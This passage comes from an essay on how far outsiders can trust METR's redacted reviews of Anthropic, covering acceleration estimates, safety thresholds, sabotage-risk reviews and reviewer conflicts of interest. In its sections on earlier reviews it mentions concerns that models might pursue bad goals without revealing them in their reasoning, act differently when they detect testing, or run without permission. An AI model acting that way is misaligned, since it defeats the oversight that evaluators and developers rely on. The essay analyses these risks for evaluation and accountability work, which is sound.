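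His argument is serious for anything that explains how to speed up research. If METR had found that a particular way of using agents saved Anthropic months, a rival could copy it. The argument is weaker for facts about the size of the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, which carries an Associated Press report, says the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A more precise estimate might interest investors and rivals, but it's hard to see how it would show anyone how to go faster. A list of the kinds of data METR saw would presumably not help them much either. Outsiders can't see the cuts, so they can't tell how many are of this kind.

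According to Rodriguez, METR says it took the doubling more seriously because of the evidence Anthropic redacted. The cuts may therefore have made the acceleration look more doubtful than it was, and someone might suspect that Anthropic made them to look safer. But the agreement let METR publish its alarming conclusion two weeks before Anthropic's share sale, so the public got the warning.

The redactions also made the argument over Ord's objection almost impossible to settle. Ord criticized the test scores, which were nearly all he could see. Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part Anthropic had left in. He may be right, but Ord can't respond to evidence he hasn't seen, and readers can't tell whether it would hold up. When a reviewer publishes a conclusion without the main evidence for it, critics can refute the evidence they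 see without undermining the conclusion.

### Anthropic's threshold and the figure of 1.97

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

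The public statement was therefore literally true. But "less than 2" also covers 1.1, and a reader would react very differently to 1.1 and 1.97 if the company had promised new precautions at 2. The estimate was also uncertain. If its margin of error was proportionally similar to that of METR's later estimate of 1.9, there was about a 46% chance that the real figure was above 2.

In a second document, dated 5 November, METR reviewed what the August report said about automated research and found that it understated the acceleration. This is probably the clearest case of a reviewer with access correcting something that outsiders could not have corrected alone. METR could compare the report's statement with the relevant figure, without having to show that Anthropic had lied.

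It was harder to say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, partly because the answer depends on what the threshold means. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just short of it if all acceleration counts, and the figure falls to about 1.7 if only the part caused by AI counts and that part is 80%. At the top of METR's wider range, the corresponding figures would be 3 and 2.6, both above the threshold. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR said she thought, from her own reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed it.

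Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. An earlier version of its prospectus had warned that it "may imminently meet" it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment of 10 November, in which Anthropic explained that its judgment came from its general pace of progress and the abilities it expected later models to have, and not from observations of its current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements could both be true, because the system card was about a single model and the amendment was about where the company's research was heading.

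METR may have forced the admission, but the earlier warning in the prospectus suggests that Anthropic was already moving towards the same view, and it had legal reasons to be accurate in a prospectus. On the day of METR's report, McCandlish had also promised that Anthropic would publish within weeks its own analysis of its pace and of where it stood against its policy. Anthropic answered the policy question in the amendment. An analysis that gave the company's reasons would be more useful to outsiders than the verdict, because they could see where Anthropic and METR read the same data differently.

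### METR's earlier verdicts

The November assessment was METR's own study. Before that, METR had mostly reviewed arguments that Anthropic had written, and its verdicts on them help show how much weight its agreement deserves.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and samples of raw data from earlier tests. It asked follow-up questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to confirm the assumptions behind its verdict. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated GPT-5, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR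 more confident that the test results were not misleading. Knowing that the questions exist does not give readers the same confidence in either case, and METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but had some reservations about the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its thinking on complex tasks. METR thought the model might not need to, because it could follow bad goals "instinctively", without writing them down in its reasoning. METR still considered this unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

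The review also improved the report before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. So a published review can understate how much the reviewer disagreed with what the company first wrote.

METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It again accepted Anthropic's rating, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It worried most that the model might have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

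The table lists these two reviews alongside the two documents from November and the May 2026 review, which found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about automated research.

| METR's document | What METR saw | What Anthropic could hold back | On the conclusion | On the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample data, written answers and interviews | Parts of its own report, and its checklist answers | Agreed that risk was very low | Mostly adequate, with 3 significant problems |
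| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other private material | Parts of its own report | Agreed that risk was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026, automated research | Some private evidence | The whole review, though it used no veto | Agreed, mainly because of outside evidence | Inadequate |
| November 2026, review of the August report | Public and private versions and other internal data | Details of the acceleration | Public report understated the acceleration | Public wording gave too low an impression of the pace |
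| November 2026, METR's own assessment | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Any non-public information, but not METR's overall conclusions | Pace had roughly doubled | Readers can judge only a small part |

A further review came out in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi writes in his heading for it that METR questioned the methods of the August risk report but affirmed that the risk was low.

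METR has thus repeatedly accepted Anthropic's rating of a risk while criticizing the case for it. A supporter of deference could argue that the company's ratings held up each time METR reviewed them. But "low" is a broad category, and METR often had its own reasons for accepting it. In 2025 it relied partly on Opus 4's limited abilities, and in 2026 on weeks or months of public use. METR would have neither reason to accept a low rating for a more capable model that Anthropic used only internally, so its past agreement is little evidence that such a rating would be right.

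Only one of the company's statements could be checked against a number, and METR found it misleading. A single case doesn't justify much generalization, but it suggests giving more weight to a reviewer's verdict on something measurable than to its agreement that a risk is "low".

### Hidden evidence that matters and hidden evidence that doesn't

Redactions sometimes leave readers less dependent on the reviewer. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the 2025 sabotage report. METR considered what the cuts covered, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any of them affected its disagreements with the report. It found that Anthropic had marked every cut in the right place and that the cuts were justified on balance.

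Only a few of the hidden details mattered to METR's view: how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize the hidden information, and the final report at least explained what Anthropic had shared with METR. A reader could then trust most of the argument without relying on METR, except on a couple of identifiable points.

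METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) achieved something similar with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examining whether AI agents used inside the companies could start operating without permission. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly said otherwise. In November, most of the best evidence was missing.

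The subject of the evidence probably explains much of the difference. Evidence that a model misbehaves in a test is embarrassing but of little use to a rival, while evidence about what speeds up research is among the most valuable things an AI company has. If that's right, outsiders will usually find it easier to get evidence about whether a particular model behaves badly than about how soon the next ones will arrive. Reviewers will have to ask for the most trust when they report on the pace of progress, even though that pace determines how long everyone has to prepare.

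Companies and reviewers could reduce how much readers must take on trust without publishing the secrets. METR's statement that the redacted evidence pointed towards a doubling is already useful, because it rules out that the hidden evidence contradicted the visible evidence. A reviewer could also say how far each hidden item moved its estimate. It might report, for example, that the published scores alone suggested an acceleration by a factor of 1.6 and that the hidden evidence raised this to 2. Ord's readers would then know how much of the conclusion his objection could affect.

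### Whether trust has only moved one step

Someone who doubts Anthropic's judgment and defers to METR instead still depends on Anthropic for the data. METR described its "pipeline of information" as relatively narrow. The two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely collected data, did analysis and gave feedback on METR's work. They were probably the best people for the job, but if they shared a mistaken assumption about how to measure progress, METR could easily have picked it up from them. In that case, METR's agreement would not be independent evidence for the assumption.

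The data a company provides can mislead even the most skilled reviewer. If there is a 15% chance that the data would mislead any careful reader, a perfect reviewer will be misled 15% of the time. Reviewers can lower that chance by asking for documents written before the review, as METR did in 2025, because the company can't have written them with the reviewer in mind. Talking privately with staff outside the team chosen for the review would also help.

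The reviewer does replace the developer as the one trusted to interpret the data and to be candid about that interpretation. Anthropic chose to write "less than a factor of 2", and METR had no reason to soften the number. An outsider who defers to METR still needs Anthropic to be honest about what its files contain, but no longer needs it to draw an unwelcome conclusion from them.

This is a real gain because companies usually find it easier to present a conclusion favourably than to falsify records. One executive can write a flattering summary, while falsifying the test scores of several models would require the cooperation of people who may object or talk. The gain is smaller if the company can leave out inconvenient files, since that requires no falsification. Outsiders also have to consider whether METR itself is biased, careless or too close to the company.

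On that last worry, it is reassuring that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Suppose a sceptical reviewer would report a doubling in pace 60% of the time if it had happened and 5% of the time if it hadn't, while a reviewer who expected a doubling would report one 90% and 45% of the time. The sceptic's report multiplies the odds of a doubling by 12, and the believer's by only 2. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer who changed their mind after seeing the data deserves more weight than one who found what they expected. METR also admitted, though it could easily have left this out, that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times and that most but not all of the staff on the project believed the pace had doubled.

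### Funding, credits and jobs

Readers who can't check a reviewer's evidence can still ask who pays for the reviewer's work. METR takes no payment for assessing companies, but they give it free model credits, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Free credits are a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, because METR can't pay its staff with them. But they let METR do work that it would otherwise have to pay for, and a company could stop providing them. They matter most for an evaluator with little other funding, which might have to drop a project if one company withdrew its credits. Readers could judge this conflict more easily if evaluators published the value of each company's credits and how much of their work used them.

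Access is a harder problem than money, because a rich donor can replace lost credits but only Anthropic can provide its internal test scores. METR (2025) announced that it wanted to regularly assess whole companies, in partnership with them, and combine the results into assessments of the industry. It can't do this if the companies stop inviting it.

If METR were afraid of losing access, it would probably go easy on the companies it reviews. But in May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and Anthropic still gave it far more data in August and employee-like access in October. This is good evidence that Anthropic has so far tolerated criticism. It is weaker evidence of how METR would treat a company that doesn't, and the companies most likely to punish a reviewer are also the least likely to invite one.

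People who move between developers and evaluators create another conflict of interest, and any rule that removes it has drawbacks. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it. One who has just left may still own shares, have friends there or bear a grudge. But former employees know where a company keeps its records and which questions its staff would prefer to avoid, and the Boeing case shows how much that knowledge can matter. There could be a waiting period, and each review could also state which of its authors had worked for the company, held shares in it or applied for a job there. METR refuses donations from developers' employees, but that addresses only part of the problem.

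None of these facts is enough to establish whether a review is right. Reviewers can read a graph correctly or misread it whether or not they have conflicts of interest. These facts matter more when the evidence is hidden, because readers then have little else by which to judge the review. Readers could assess METR's explanation of why twelvefold polls are weak evidence about the whole company without knowing who funds METR.

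### One reviewer and one willing company

METR wrote all five reviews in the table. If it has a blind spot, such as relying too much on benchmarks that are easy to grade, the reviews could all repeat the same error and seem to confirm one another. METR (2026) also says its review of Opus 4.6 drew on preliminary results from several of its own unreleased evaluations, so readers could not see all the evidence from outside Anthropic either.

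METR has already written the 100-page report, so a second team wouldn't have to start again. It could read the report under the same secrecy, reach its own conclusion about the acceleration and publish only that. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the second team reached its conclusion before learning METR's. Each extra reader increases the chance of a leak, but a handful of reviewers would add little to the number of Anthropic employees who already know parts of the story. Zvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report from Anthropic, which would not require the company's consent.

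Review by invitation also distorts comparisons between companies. Nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so METR's result doesn't show that Anthropic is speeding up more than they are. Anthropic got the alarming headlines because it had opened its files. If readers hold this against Anthropic and assume that the others haven't sped up, rivals will learn that it is safer not to invite reviewers. It would be fairer to assume that companies with similar models and ways of using them have sped up too, until they produce evidence that they haven't.

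Outsiders responded to METR's report in very different ways. Zvi changed his views only slightly because he had expected something like it. Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecast had been much lower, said he had been seriously wrong, according to Rodriguez. Shlegeris came to think there was about a one in three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within a year. The report only partly supports that forecast, because METR measured the recent pace on well-specified tasks, and a prediction about superintelligence also depends on whether the pace will keep rising and whether progress on messier work will follow. Outsiders can therefore fully trust METR's measurement without accepting what other people infer from it.

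Outsiders will be able to test part of METR's conclusion. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following twelve months, though it was not confident. In the invented example, the index should rise by about another 19 points if the recent pace continues, and by about 14 if Ord is right and no second jump occurs. Outsiders can run many of the benchmarks on any model that Anthropic releases in that time. But Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run and may keep its best models private, either of which would make progress look slower. A large rise would still be strong evidence for METR's conclusion and would give METR the kind of track record that Goldman thought a novice should look for.
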